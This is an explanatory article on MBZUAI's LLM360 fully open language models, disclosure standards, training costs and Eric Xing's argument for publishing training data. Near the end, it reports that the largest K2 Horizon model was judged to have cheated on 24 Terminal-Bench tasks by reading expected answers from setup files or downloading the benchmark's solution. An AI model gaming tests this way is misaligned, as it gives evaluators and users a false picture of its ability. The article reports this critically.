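# MBZUAI's fully open language models and Eric Xing's case for publishing training data

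## What "fully open" means for a language model

A language model is fully open if its developer publishes the finished model along with the text it was trained on, the training code, the logs and the copies of the model saved during training. For most models that companies advertise as open, the developers publish only the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights can run and modify the model but cannot look up what text it was trained on. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a state-funded university in Abu Dhabi, has published fully open models since December 2023 through a project called LLM360. MBZUAI's president, the machine-learning researcher Eric Xing, argues that publishing the weights alone is not enough.

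### How developers make a language model

To build a language model, developers first collect text from web crawls, books, scientific papers and code repositories. They remove duplicates and whatever their filters mark as junk, then split the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They decide how much of each source to use and shuffle the result. At that point, they have a dataset, the programs that cleaned it, the proportion of each source and a fixed order for the data.

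Pre-training is the long stage that follows. The model takes in a batch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the tokens that actually came next and computes a gradient for each weight, which is the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. The usual algorithm, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g for recent gradients g and v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g² for their squares. It then moves the weight by an amount proportional to m/√v rather than to g itself. These averages are called the optimizer state. LLM360's first model, Amber, used β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, so its averages covered roughly the last ten and twenty steps.

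Training runs last weeks or months, and hardware can fail along the way, so the training program regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model at that moment. It also logs the model's error, the size of the gradients and the results of periodic tests. Most of a training history therefore exists by the end of a run, even if nobody plans to publish it.

Several shorter stages usually follow pretraining. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model trained on AMD chips, lists mid-training and an extension to longer documents, then post-training, which consists of fine-tuning on example answers, tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. Each stage has its own data and produces its own checkpoint, and Instella's makers released a checkpoint from every stage.

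### Who runs LLM360

LLM360 began as a joint effort of the university and Petuum, an AI company that Xing founded. According to its website, Petuum raised $108 million from investors led by SoftBank. MBZUAI named the company first on the university's blog, writing that Petuum "in collaboration with MBZUAI" was presenting the framework. In its launch post, LLM360 (2023) thanked both as sponsors, along with the chip maker Cerebras. The project now belongs with the university's Institute of Foundation Models, whose page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, includes LLM360's description of itself.

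The university has given two dates for the institute's founding. *Innovation accelerated* (2023) announced on October 17, 2023, that the university had launched the institute. MBZUAI (2025) announced a launch again on May 22, 2025, when a laboratory in Sunnyvale, California, joined the ones in Abu Dhabi and Paris, and a September 2026 release from MBZUAI (2026) describes the institute as "established in May 2025". Given the earlier announcement, the institute dates from October 2023, and it expanded to three sites in May 2025.

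### Seven items, and what each is good for

*LLM360* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the project, compared 16 models on the disclosure of seven items from pre-training. Three of the models show the range of disclosure: Pythia, a family of research models from the nonprofit EleutherAI; Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023; and Mistral 7B, which the French company Mistral released two months later.

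| Item | What an outsider can do with it | Pythia | Llama 2 | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training code | Rerun the procedure, reuse it, find its bugs | Yes | No | No |
| Configuration | Copy the settings, such as learning rate and batch size | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model checkpoints | Follow abilities as they develop; branch off midway | Yes | No | No |
| Optimizer states | Resume a run exactly where it stood | Yes | No | No |
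| Data mix | See the sources and their proportions | Yes | No | No |
| Data order | Tell which text came before a given checkpoint | Yes | No | No |
| Available data | Search the text for test questions or private details | Yes | No | No |

The table has a question mark for Mistral's number of training tokens because the figure was unknown. Pythia, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and BLOOM all have full rows, and all predate LLM360. LLM360 aimed to keep that level of disclosure at the scale of newer models. Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, and Amber was trained on about 1.3 trillion.

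A later outside audit is consistent with LLM360's findings, which matters because LLM360 could be suspected of choosing criteria that its own models would pass. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored 41 model releases on 24 indicators from an existing transparency index and gave Mistral 7B one point and Llama 2 six. None of the 27 weights-only releases in their sample came with training code or with data that an outsider could replicate. That result is partly guaranteed because they used access to code and data to sort the releases into groups, but the scores for individual models do not have this problem.

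*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one released with complete weights, a description of its architecture and enough code to compute the full probability distribution for any input. Researchers can probe such a model's internals or tune it for a new purpose, but they lack a full record of how it was trained.

Attempts to copy Meta's first LLaMA show how much withheld data and processing code matter. Meta disclosed the model's configuration and data mix but released neither the data nor the code used to process it. Outsiders assembled a dataset, RedPajama, to match the description, but Liu and colleagues report that models trained on it still scored below LLaMA on tests. Their own model, Amber, followed LLaMA's settings as closely as they could manage and also lagged well behind, which they attribute largely to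 the missing details about Meta's data. That explanation is plausible, but faults in the Amber run, including early checkpoints saved at too low a precision, may also have contributed.

Checkpoints let people with little money do experiments that would otherwise need a full training run. A team that wants a medical or legal model can take a checkpoint from halfway through somebody else's run and continue training on its own text. A team that wonders whether more Wikipedia would help can raise Wikipedia's share of the data from some checkpoint onward and compare the results. A faithful restart also needs the optimizer states. Without them, the averages m and v begin again from zero, and the first steps can go badly. The Amber team failed to save the optimizer states and suspects that this is why the error became undefined on four of the 360 chunks of data. Its comparison table nevertheless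 has a tick for Amber under optimizer states, so it is worth checking the table against the text.

Training code has the clearest record of reuse. The developers of two later models in the comparison, INCITE and MPT, used the code that EleutherAI released for GPT-NeoX.

The table has no column for logs, although LLM360 publishes them, and none for license terms or post-training. It also doesn't show how easy the released material is to use. *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the report on the project's 65-billion-parameter model, partly fills these gaps with three principles. Reproducibility means that others can replicate the results from the code, data and configurations. Transparency means documenting every stage in language that people outside the team can follow. Accessibility means reducing the resources needed to use the material, for instance by posting logs and sample outputs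 that anyone can browse without a GPU. Accessibility also places demands on the publisher. The team had saved 360 checkpoints from the first stage of training, but each took up more than 100 gigabytes, and it had uploaded 120. The institute calls the whole standard "360-open", a term that appears in the subtitle of *K2-V2* (2025).

### Open source is a different standard

The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the definition of open-source software, issued a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It is based on four freedoms, to use, study, modify and share a system. To let people exercise them, a developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and for processing the data, and "data information", which means enough detail about the data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The developer does not have to release the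 dataset itself. The definition mentions intermediate checkpoints and the optimizer state only as examples of what a developer might include, and it does not mention data order.

The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* is stricter than its definition, which calls only for descriptions and listings of the data. According to the FAQ, data that anyone may legally copy and reshare "must be shared". Developers have to say where to get data that is only viewable online or on sale, and provide a detailed description of data that nobody may pass on, such as patient records.

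The Open Source Initiative does not require developers to release all their training data, mostly for legal reasons. Its *Explaining the concept of Data information* calls sharing datasets "full of traps" because privacy, copyright and trade secret laws all apply and differ between countries. The organization argues that requiring all the data would shut open-source AI out of medicine and limit it to models that can be trained on open data alone. It also argues that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily use its training data, and that volunteers in the drafting process rated the training and processing code as more important for that purpose. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) noted that the data clause was still contentious when the definition came out.

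The argument is sound for modifying a model but weaker for studying one, which is also among the four freedoms. To find out whether a model did well on a test because the questions were in its training data, someone needs to search the text itself, and even a thorough description of it is not enough.

The two standards overlap, but each requires something the other doesn't. Volunteers testing the definition passed Pythia, Amber and LLM360's second model, Crystal, and failed Llama 2. BLOOM has all seven ticks in LLM360's table but would have needed a different license to pass. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also places BLOOM one step below "fully open" because of restrictions on its use, and it doesn't require checkpoints or logs at any step. "Fully open" can therefore refer to the license or to the training history, and LLM360's standard is distinctive in requiring the history.

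### Three hard cases

Many would call a model fully open if its developer published a data recipe, meaning instructions and code for rebuilding the dataset, instead of the dataset itself. *Instella* (2025) counts recipes as sufficient, and LLM360's criterion for available data accepts "reconstruction scripts", although its launch post had promised the entire tokenized dataset. For the K2 Horizon models of September 2026, the institute offers recipes where it cannot redistribute the text. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), from a Swiss project, shows that developers can still meet the stricter standard of releasing the data itself, since every dataset used in training is available for download.

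A recipe for rebuilding training data is as good as the data only if somebody can run it and get the same data back. Until someone outside the developer has run it, it is best treated as good documentation. Rebuilding can work when the inputs are archived snapshots of the web and the code is complete. It fails when pages have disappeared or the developer bought some of the text, and then searching the rebuilt copy for test questions gives little evidence about whether the original contained them. Even with a perfect recipe, each user must repeat the processing, which for trillions of tokens is beyond most university groups.

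In the 2023 comparison, OpenLLaMA and INCITE had all their training data available, but not the order in which it was used. With the data alone, an outsider can look for contamination, count languages or train a new model on a fresh shuffle, but can't match a checkpoint to the text that preceded it. Liu and colleagues used that match to study memorization in Amber. They took 1,000 sequences from each of the 360 chunks of training data, gave selected checkpoints the first 32 tokens of each sequence, and counted how many of the next 32 the model reproduced. The model reproduced all 32 for more than 1% of sequences, and each checkpoint reproduced the text it had been trained on most recently much better than earlier text.

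The order of the training data also helps establish where a model came from. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) reports that language models retain detectable traces of this order, and that the traces appear in the text they generate. Since developers shuffle their data at random, a model trained independently should not favor the later parts of another model's sequence, and one that does is probably a copy or a descendant. A release without the order lets outsiders audit the data but not answer most questions about the course of training. Developers can easily fill this gap by publishing the random seed and the loading code, which are enough to recreate the sequence.

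In the last case, a model is not fully open because its base model's training data is secret, even though the laboratory that tuned it published every example and script it used. LLM360's seven items all concern pre-training, so a model tuned from Llama 2 gets the same single tick as Llama 2, however much its developers disclose about the tuning. The Open Source Initiative's rule gives the same result because it covers the data information and code behind the weights, which come mostly from the base model's training. Islam and Zaman give no credit for disclosures about later tuning, and cite experiments in which differences in pre-training still showed after identical post-training. MBZUAI faced this problem in its own K2 Think series of reasoning models. In January 2026 MBZUAI (2026) and its partners presented K2 Think V2, which is built on the institute's own K2-V2 base, as the first in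 the series to be open from end to end.

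## What MBZUAI published, from Amber to K2 Horizon

LLM360's models came out in four rounds: Amber and Crystal in December 2023, K2-65B in 2024, K2-V2 in December 2025 and K2 Horizon in September 2026. In each round the developers published far more than weights, but each release has gaps by the project's own standard. Amber has no optimizer states, K2-65B lacks most of its checkpoints, and K2 Horizon came out before much of its data did.

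### Amber and Crystal

Amber has 6.7 billion parameters, or weights. Its developers combined several public collections without further cleaning, for a total of 1.26 trillion tokens. A little over half came from the web-text dataset RefinedWeb, and 292 billion tokens were program code. The rest came from another web collection, scientific papers, books, Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The developers shuffled the text, cut it into 360 chunks of about 3.5 billion tokens, saved a checkpoint after training on each chunk, and published the chunks and checkpoints.

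However, the chunks and checkpoints are slightly mismatched. Liu and colleagues skipped four chunks on which the error became undefined. They tried those chunks again at the end of training, but the error recurred, so they completed the run by training on the first four chunks a second time. For studies of what Amber memorized, four published chunks therefore count as unused and four others as used twice. The skipped chunks failed both times, which suggests that the cause is in the text rather than in the missing optimizer states that the team suspects. Outsiders could look for the problem in the text because the chunks are public.

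Amber's early checkpoints are rounded copies of the model, because the training program kept the weights at 32-bit precision but at first saved them at 16-bit.

Crystal, which the team first called CrystalCoder, is the same size as Amber and trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens in three stages. The first used 345 billion tokens, about 95% of them ordinary text. The second used 927 billion, of which 63% were code. The third added roughly 100 billion, mostly Python and the languages used to build web pages. Tao, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *CRYSTAL* that the last stage raised the model's score on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs, from 23.9 to 28.4. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, fell from 72.9 to 70.4. Because the team released checkpoints as well as the final weights, users who prefer the higher HellaSwag score can start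 from the end of the second stage.

The number of Crystal checkpoints is unclear. Liu and colleagues give 143, while Tao and colleagues give 136 in their abstract and 152 in their introduction. Crystal may be harder to retrain than its size suggests, because the team trained it for 37 days on 16 Cerebras CS-2 machines instead of GPUs. A laboratory without these machines would probably have to adapt the code.

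### K2-65B

K2-65B, which its developers call K2 Diamond in their technical report, is almost ten times the size of Amber. It is unrelated to Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The developers trained K2-65B on 480 Nvidia A100 GPUs. In the main stage of training, its context, the amount of text it can take in at once, was 2,048 tokens. A second stage of 69.3 billion tokens extended the context to 8,192 tokens and raised the share of mathematics in the data from 1% to 40% and of code from about 10% to 30%.

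The most valuable part of the release for researchers is the exact data sequence, divided into chunks that correspond to the checkpoints. Liu and colleagues kept the proportions of the sources nearly constant from chunk to chunk within each stage, so a change in the mix is unlikely to explain an ability that appears suddenly between two checkpoints of the same stage.

The sequence also helps where the developers' descriptions disagree. In the technical report, they write that they repeated books and Stack Exchange three times, but on the model's page, LLM360's *K2*, they list both with a multiplier of one. The report seems right, since the page lists 80.6 billion tokens of books and 61.1 billion of Stack Exchange, nearly three times Amber's figures for the same sources. Anyone can check this by counting the copies in the data, whereas a written description alone would let outsiders do little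 more than infer it.

The report gives a total of 1.4 trillion tokens for the main stage, but the sources on the model's page add up to 1.3 trillion. Adding the second stage brings that to 1.37 trillion, so 1.4 trillion is probably a rounded figure for the whole run.

The team also published two models damaged by loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in a model's error during training. Most of K2-65B's spikes did little harm, because they came with very large gradients and the training program scaled down any gradient above a set size. Two did more harm because they lasted more than 100 steps and included steps with small gradients, which the limit did not affect. After finding that such long spikes worsened the model's test results, the team restarted training from earlier checkpoints. It also let training continue for a few steps past each of the two spikes and saved the damaged models, which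 are listed in LLM360's *K2-V1* collection as K2-Spike-1 and K2-Spike-2.

The regular checkpoints could easily have missed these spikes. Each chunk took roughly 860 training steps, so a spike of about a hundred steps could begin and end between two checkpoints, and the restart removed it from the final run. Researchers need the extra copies to study what a spike does to a large model's weights.

K2-65B's clearest shortfall is in its checkpoints. When the team wrote the report, it had uploaded only 140 of 380, including all 20 from the second stage, because it lacked storage. At two bytes per weight, each checkpoint takes up 130 gigabytes, so the other 240 would need about 31 terabytes. Liu and colleagues describe the uploaded checkpoints as evenly spaced, which would mean one for every 11 billion tokens in the main stage. But the model's page links to ten with consecutive numbers, 351 to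 360, so researchers should check the repository before planning an experiment.

The report's list of released items doesn't include optimizer states either. At 32-bit precision, Adam's two averages would take 520 gigabytes per checkpoint, four times as much as the weights.

The rest of the release includes the training logs, galleries of the model's answers at different checkpoints, and the code for preparing data, training and fine-tuning. The team also released a chat version, K2 Chat, with its tuning data and recipes. The code and weights are under the Apache 2.0 license, which allows commercial use. The dataset has a separate license that covers the compilation but not the underlying text, so it doesn't settle what users may do with the books and web pages inside.

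### The compute claim and the cost of a rerun

On the model's page, LLM360 advertises K2-65B as "outperforming Llama 2 70B using 35% less compute". A standard rule of thumb is enough to check the percentage. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Computing the gradients takes about twice as many again. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens:

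- K2-65B: 6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion = 5.46 × 10²³ operations
- Llama 2 70B: 6 × 70 billion × 2.0 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ operations

The first figure is 65% of the second, so the claimed saving of 35% is correct. Most of the saving comes from training on 30% fewer tokens, since K2-65B is only 7% smaller. The saving is 36% if the whole run used 1.37 trillion tokens and 32% if the second stage added to the 1.4 trillion, so the doubt about the token count makes little difference.

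Elsewhere, the developers use a weaker word than "outperforming". In the technical report, Liu and colleagues write that K2-65B "rivals" Llama 2 70B, matching it on various standard tests and beating it in mathematics, coding and medicine. The compute figures cover only the finished runs, not trial runs or the steps that K2-65B's developers discarded after the spikes.

The same arithmetic can be used to estimate the cost of repeating the run. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, and training programs reach only part of that. At an assumed 40%, 480 GPUs perform 6.0 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and would finish the run in 9.1 million seconds, or about 105 days. That is 1.2 million GPU-hours, which would cost $1.2 million at a rental price of one dollar per GPU-hour, or $2.4 million at two dollars.

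The 40% assumption is reasonable but slightly optimistic, judging by Amber's training speed. Amber's 224 A100s processed 582,400 tokens a second, about a third of their peak speed. At the same share of peak speed, training K2-65B would take around 126 days. In their paper on Amber, Liu and colleagues report that a better way of dividing the work among GPUs was up to 15% faster, and K2-65B's developers used a method of that kind.

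Neither estimate accounts for hardware failures. K2-65B's developers had hardware trouble almost every week, and one failed GPU was enough to stop the whole job. They kept four spare servers of eight GPUs each and restarted from the latest checkpoint. They saved a checkpoint about every seven hours, so they could lose up to seven hours of work each time.

### K2-V2

K2-V2 has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 12 trillion tokens, nearly nine times as many as K2-65B. Four mid-training stages then added a total of 2.7 trillion tokens and extended the context from 8,192 tokens to 524,288. The release goes beyond LLM360's seven pre-training items. The model's page, *K2-V2*, links to separate datasets for pre-training, mid-training and fine-tuning, and the developers uploaded checkpoints from pre-training and every mid-training stage.

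These checkpoints show when the model became good at mathematics. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 27.8 after pre-training, 41.1 after the second mid-training stage and 94.7 after the third. The developers had collected more than 250 million mathematical problems for mid-training and used other models to generate worked solutions. A jump that large raises the question of whether the training text included any test problems. To keep them out, the team used only the training portions of its source datasets, according to *K2-V2*. The mid-training dataset is public, so other people can search it for test problems.

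The developers describe the pre-training mix in similar detail. About 57% was English web text, 16% was web text with machine-written questions and answers added, and 14% was code. They removed duplicate web pages but used the number of copies to decide how often to repeat each page. A page with two to five copies got a weight of three, and one with more than a thousand got a weight of ten. They also disclose a bug that left some longer documents without questions and answers.

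K2-V2's data is harder to trace than K2-65B's. The project's *K2-V2* collection lists three datasets, and neither the code dataset RefineCode nor the Arabic web text, which made up 2% of the mix, appears there under its own name. The model's page also links to datasets instead of a sequence of chunks matched to checkpoints. A researcher who wants to know what K2-V2 had trained on by a given checkpoint may have to rebuild the order from the published proportions and the training code.

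### K2 Horizon and its late data

The institute released K2 Horizon, a family of six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters, on September 3, 2026. Two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The largest uses about 23 billion of its 375 billion. Four of the six trained on the same 22 trillion tokens with the same recipe, including two pairs that trained on identical batches. Researchers can therefore compare models of different sizes and designs while holding the data fixed, which LLM360's earlier releases did not allow.

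The compute rule also works for mixture-of-experts models if it counts only the active parameters. The table applies the rule only to pre-training and shows how many days that would take on the 480 GPUs used to train K2-65B, running at 40% of their peak speed.

| Model | Parameters in use per token | Pre-training tokens | Operations | Days on 480 A100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amber | 6.7 billion | 1.26 trillion | 5.1 × 10²² | 10 |
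| Crystal | 6.7 billion | 1.37 trillion | 5.5 × 10²² | 11 |
| K2-65B | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 105 |
| K2-V2 | 70 billion | 12.25 trillion | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | 990 |
| K2 Horizon 32B | 32 billion | 22 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 820 |
| K2 Horizon 375B | 24 billion | 15.1 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 410 |

Repeating K2-V2's pre-training would take this cluster 2.7 years. Repeating that of Horizon's largest model would take less than half as long, despite the model's size, but still more than a year.

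MBZUAI prematurely called K2 Horizon "the largest fully open model release in AI history" in its launch statement. A day after the launch, Cornelißen (2026) reported in the German news article *K2 Horizon* that the pre-training and mid-training datasets linked from the models' pages returned an access error. Neither dataset was among the 17 that the institute listed as public.

The institute (IFM) also gave conflicting descriptions of its releases on the models' pages. In *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*, it described the training data and code as public. In *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF*, it promised to release the code later, along with either the data or a recipe. In *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, the page for the largest model, it said it had released the final checkpoint and that the intermediate checkpoints, data and training code "will be released".

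Some of the data was already available under other names. On September 3, IFM's *TxT360 v2* page for Horizon's web text showed sample documents with their web addresses and dates. IFM's *SFT-Reasoning* page for a set of instruction-following data had a description that day, but Hugging Face detected no data files there. By LLM360's definition, then, the largest model was not yet fully open when MBZUAI announced it.

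The technical report that followed in November, *K2-Horizon* (2026), has a much fuller inventory. It lists 380 checkpoints across the six models, logs from 58 training runs, 17 code repositories and 21.6 terabytes of pre-training data in five datasets, with a public link for every entry. The checkpoints come from every stage of training, and 68 of them are from the largest model. The inventory doesn't list optimizer states.

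It also contains no mid-training or post-training datasets, only the programs that produced them. This makes it less open than K2-V2, whose developers published the data for both mid-training and fine-tuning. For the largest Horizon model, the missing text includes about 1.9 trillion tokens of mid-training data and 330 billion tokens for fine-tuning. Where the programs use language models to write new text, a second run will usually produce different text, so outsiders can't reliably check the original for test questions. K2-V2's mathematics scores suggest that this check matters a great deal for mid-training data.

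The pre-training data may not be complete either. The technical report has separate sections on public sources and multilingual text, but the five datasets cover web text, mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning behaviors. Anyone reassembling the 22 trillion tokens may therefore have to get some of them from other publishers.

The best place to look for any of these releases is the Institute of Foundation Models' Hugging Face account, where K2-65B now appears as IFM/K2. The institute keeps the old LLM360 account only to support existing links, and that account's page shows no models or datasets. Downloading all 21.6 terabytes of Horizon's listed data would take about two days at one gigabit per second. The checkpoints would take about six more days if each is as large as its model's final weights. The institute also provides code that reads the datasets over the network, so researchers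 can search the text without storing it.

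## Xing's case for publishing training data, and the objections

Eric Xing argued most plainly for open data at the launch of K2 Horizon in September 2026. The technology site tbreak quotes him as saying, "Open source is much more than open weights." He said science works when other people can see the data, follow the method, reproduce the result and improve on it. In MBZUAI's launch statement, he added that progress depends on being able to examine AI and build on it, and that access through a company's interface is not enough.

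His earlier statements defend openness without singling out data. In an interview with the newsletter The Deep View in about 2024, he listed the weights, checkpoints and code that LLM360 publishes and didn't mention the data. He argued that people who have only the weights can use and extend a model but must wait for its owner's next version. LLM360, he said, wants researchers to be able to reproduce its results, "good and bad". He also doubted that secrecy brings security, since secrets get out eventually. He said he felt safer with a car that any garage could repair than with one only its maker understood. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, according to MBZUAI's *Eric Xing explores the ‘next phase of intelligence’ at Davos* (2026), he argued that harm comes from people who misuse technology and that closing the source doesn't stop them.

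The detailed argument for publishing data comes from LLM360's papers. Liu and colleagues argue that outsiders need the training text to trace a model's biases and to find test questions that leaked into it. They also point out that anyone who tunes a model further needs to know which text it was already trained on, because repeated text can make a model worse.

Xing's case depends on four premises: science needs reproducible results, publishing training data lets others check a developer's claims, developers are allowed to publish the data, and publishing it adds little risk.

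### Can anyone reproduce the results?

LLM360's own evidence that data matter for reproduction is that Amber scored an average of 4.5 points lower than Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. OpenLLaMA-v2, another team's attempt to copy LLaMA, is a useful comparison because its data were close to Amber's.

| Test | LLaMA 7B | Amber | OpenLLaMA-v2 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC (school science) | 50.9 | 41.9 | 43.7 |
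| HellaSwag (sensible endings) | 77.8 | 74.1 | 72.2 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 35.7 | 30.8 | 41.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 34.3 | 34.0 | 35.5 |
| Average | 49.7 | 45.2 | 48.2 |

The average scores give little support to Liu and colleagues' explanation that Meta's undisclosed data caused the gap between Amber and LLaMA. OpenLLaMA-v2 closed two-thirds of that gap without Meta's data, so faults in Amber's training could account for much of it. The individual tests support the explanation better. OpenLLaMA-v2's advantage over Amber comes almost entirely from MMLU, and both models score at least seven points below LLaMA on ARC. Something in Meta's data may well have helped with ARC, but it is hard to be sure with only one training run per model.

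Because Amber's data are public, someone could settle part of this by retraining Amber without the faults. Using the same arithmetic as for K2-65B above, that would take about 115,000 GPU-hours, or $115,000 to $230,000 at one to two dollars an hour, which a well-funded university group could manage. Repeating K2-V2's pre-training in full would cost about 100 times as much, more than nearly anyone the release is meant to help could afford. Liu and colleagues concede that many academic groups can't afford pre-training, and hope that the published record will let people understand the process without repeating it.

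Outsiders can run smaller versions of the experiment, but these can give the wrong answer, as the institute found when it chose the data for K2 Horizon. According to *K2-Horizon*, the team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each of three candidate mixes. The mix with the most instruction-style text came first, averaging 40.5 over 13 tests, and the mix with the most web text came last with 36.6. The team then trained 33 small models on each mix, fitted curves to their errors and used the curves to predict scores for a full-size model of 31 billion parameters. The predicted order was the reverse, with the web-heavy mix at 57.4 and the instruction-heavy one at 55.1.

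The institute followed the prediction, which may have been right. But the prediction relied on extending the curves to about 340 times more training text than any of the small models had seen, and only a large training run on a rejected mix could test that. Publishing the data makes such a run possible but doesn't make it affordable. The first premise therefore holds fully for models of Amber's size. For larger models, openness mainly allows partial checks, such as continuing training from a checkpoint or searching the text.

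### K2 Think and the leaked test questions

Partial checks can still be powerful, and the best example reflected badly on MBZUAI itself. On September 9, 2025, the university and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, launched K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model that MBZUAI (2025) called "a leading open-source system for advanced AI reasoning". According to the announcement, it outperformed models 20 times larger.

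The university had tuned K2 Think from Qwen2.5-32B, for which the Chinese developer Alibaba published the weights but not the training data. *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) names the two public datasets used for tuning. AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled contains worked solutions, and Guru contains nearly 92,000 problems with answers that a program can check. The finished system also used other models, one to write a plan before K2 Think started on a question and one to choose the best of its three answers.

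Researchers at ETH Zurich searched the tuning data for the questions MBZUAI had used to test the system. They found at least 87 of the 173 olympiad-level math problems in Omni-MATH-HARD and about 22% of the samples from LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

The mathematics overlap undermines the main claim because of how Cheng and colleagues calculated their headline score. They pooled the questions from four mathematics tests, and Omni-MATH-HARD supplied 173 of the 263. Their own figures are enough to recalculate the comparison without it:

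| System | All four tests, pooled | Without Omni-MATH-HARD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| K2 Think | 68.0 | 81.9 |
| K2 Think without the helper models | 63.6 | 76.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 67.2 | 85.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 64.4 | 86.0 |

K2 Think's lead over the two larger models disappears. It stays ahead of the other models of about its size, but only with its helpers, which those models didn't have.

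None of this proves that K2 Think had memorized the 87 problems. OpenAI and DeepSeek may have trained their rival models on them too, but outsiders can't check because both companies keep their training data secret. Nor can anyone check whether Qwen2.5 had been trained on the problems before MBZUAI began tuning it. Publishing training data therefore lets outsiders catch a developer training on test problems, while developers who keep their data secret get the benefit of the doubt. Readers could correct for this by trusting test scores less when the training data are secret.

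The September 15, 2025 version of the K2 Think paper gives the original scores, and its results section doesn't mention the overlap. The university switched to its own base model for K2 Think V2, which addresses the complaint about Qwen's secret data but doesn't change the 2025 scores.

The case is strong evidence for publishing tuning data, which LLM360's original seven items don't include. It also counts against K2 Horizon, because outsiders can't repeat ETH's search on the model's unpublished mid-training and post-training data. Hector Liu, who directs the institute's Silicon Valley laboratory, had nonetheless said at the launch that developers could "verify every claim we make along the way".

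They have to rely on the institute's own search instead. The team searched its training data for questions from 208 tests, then removed the matching documents for 18 of them. The institute reports scores on LiveCodeBench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but neither is among the 18. The team also warns that its method misses paraphrased or translated questions.

Paraphrases are a particular worry because language models wrote roughly 10 trillion tokens of Horizon's pre-training text. Much of it came from OpenAI's GPT-OSS, whose training data are secret. If GPT-OSS had memorized a test question, it could have produced a reworded version in the new text, and the search would probably have missed it. Publishing the output of such a model doesn't reveal what the model was trained on.

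Some scores are inflated for reasons unrelated to training data. The institute had another model review 500 successful attempts by the largest Horizon model at Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. The reviewer judged that the model had cheated in 24 of them, for instance by finding the expected answer in a setup file or downloading the benchmark's solution. Counting those as failures lowers the score from 70.2% to 66.9%. Outsiders need transcripts of the test runs to catch this kind of cheating.

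### May developers share the text?

This is the weakest premise. K2-65B's technical report prints a sample from the books in the model's training data, and the sample includes the words "All rights reserved". The dataset's license doesn't cover the underlying text, so people who download the dataset have no permission from the author or publisher.

The best-known court rulings of 2025 concern training on text, not distributing it, so they don't solve the problem. In June, two federal judges in California ruled that Anthropic's and Meta's training of language models on books was fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission. The judge in Anthropic's case did not extend this to pirated books the company had kept in a permanent library, and Anthropic later agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement. The judge in Meta's case said other authors might win with better evidence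 of harm to their sales.

European courts disagreed that November about whether a model itself contains copies. A Munich court held that song lyrics OpenAI's models had memorized counted as copies. In a case brought by Getty Images, the High Court in London held that an image model's weights were not an infringing copy. A copyright holder has a much easier case against a downloadable collection of books, because it contains the books and readers could use it instead of buying them.

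The institute itself has become more cautious about publishing training data. For K2 Horizon, it drew on public datasets with about 9.4 trillion tokens of available text, including several from the chip maker Nvidia. It used these under their original licenses and does not redistribute them. It also withholds its multilingual data, including an Arabic collection that contains books and news. Outsiders may have trouble obtaining the same Arabic text.

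A hosted search service could avoid some of the difficulty. The institute has already built a search engine over 994 million documents to help write Horizon's synthetic data, and one eight-GPU server could answer about 19 queries a second. If developers opened such a service to the public, people could search the training data for test questions or their own writing without receiving a full copy. This would help them check claims about the model, but it would do little for reproduction because they couldn't use the service to retrain the model.

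Releasing data also exposes more personal information than releasing weights, though weights may expose some too. In the memorization study described earlier, Amber could continue more than 1% of the sampled sequences word for word. Its training text fills about 615 million sequences of 2,048 tokens, so 1% would be about six million passages. Many are probably license notices and other text that appears all over the web, but some could be private. Amber's recall of a given chunk fell a little after training moved on, then rose again, which suggests that models don't simply lose old text.

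Still, extracting a passage this way requires its opening words, whereas someone with the dataset can read all of it. The usual reply is that most of the text was already on the public web. That is true, but someone who takes down a web page can't remove the copies in a dataset that thousands of people have downloaded.

The Deep View's *Eric Xing and the Age of AI Empowerment* cites a Stanford investigation that found hundreds of instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, an open image dataset that developers had used to train popular image models. Publishing the dataset had helped spread the material, but it also let outside investigators find it. Developers should screen data before publishing it, because removing material later doesn't delete existing copies.

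### Does openness add risk?

K2-65B's developers reasoned that releasing it added little danger because better open-weight models already existed. The largest K2 Horizon model also mostly trails an open-weight model. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, beats it on 14 of the 17 measures for which the institute gives both scores.

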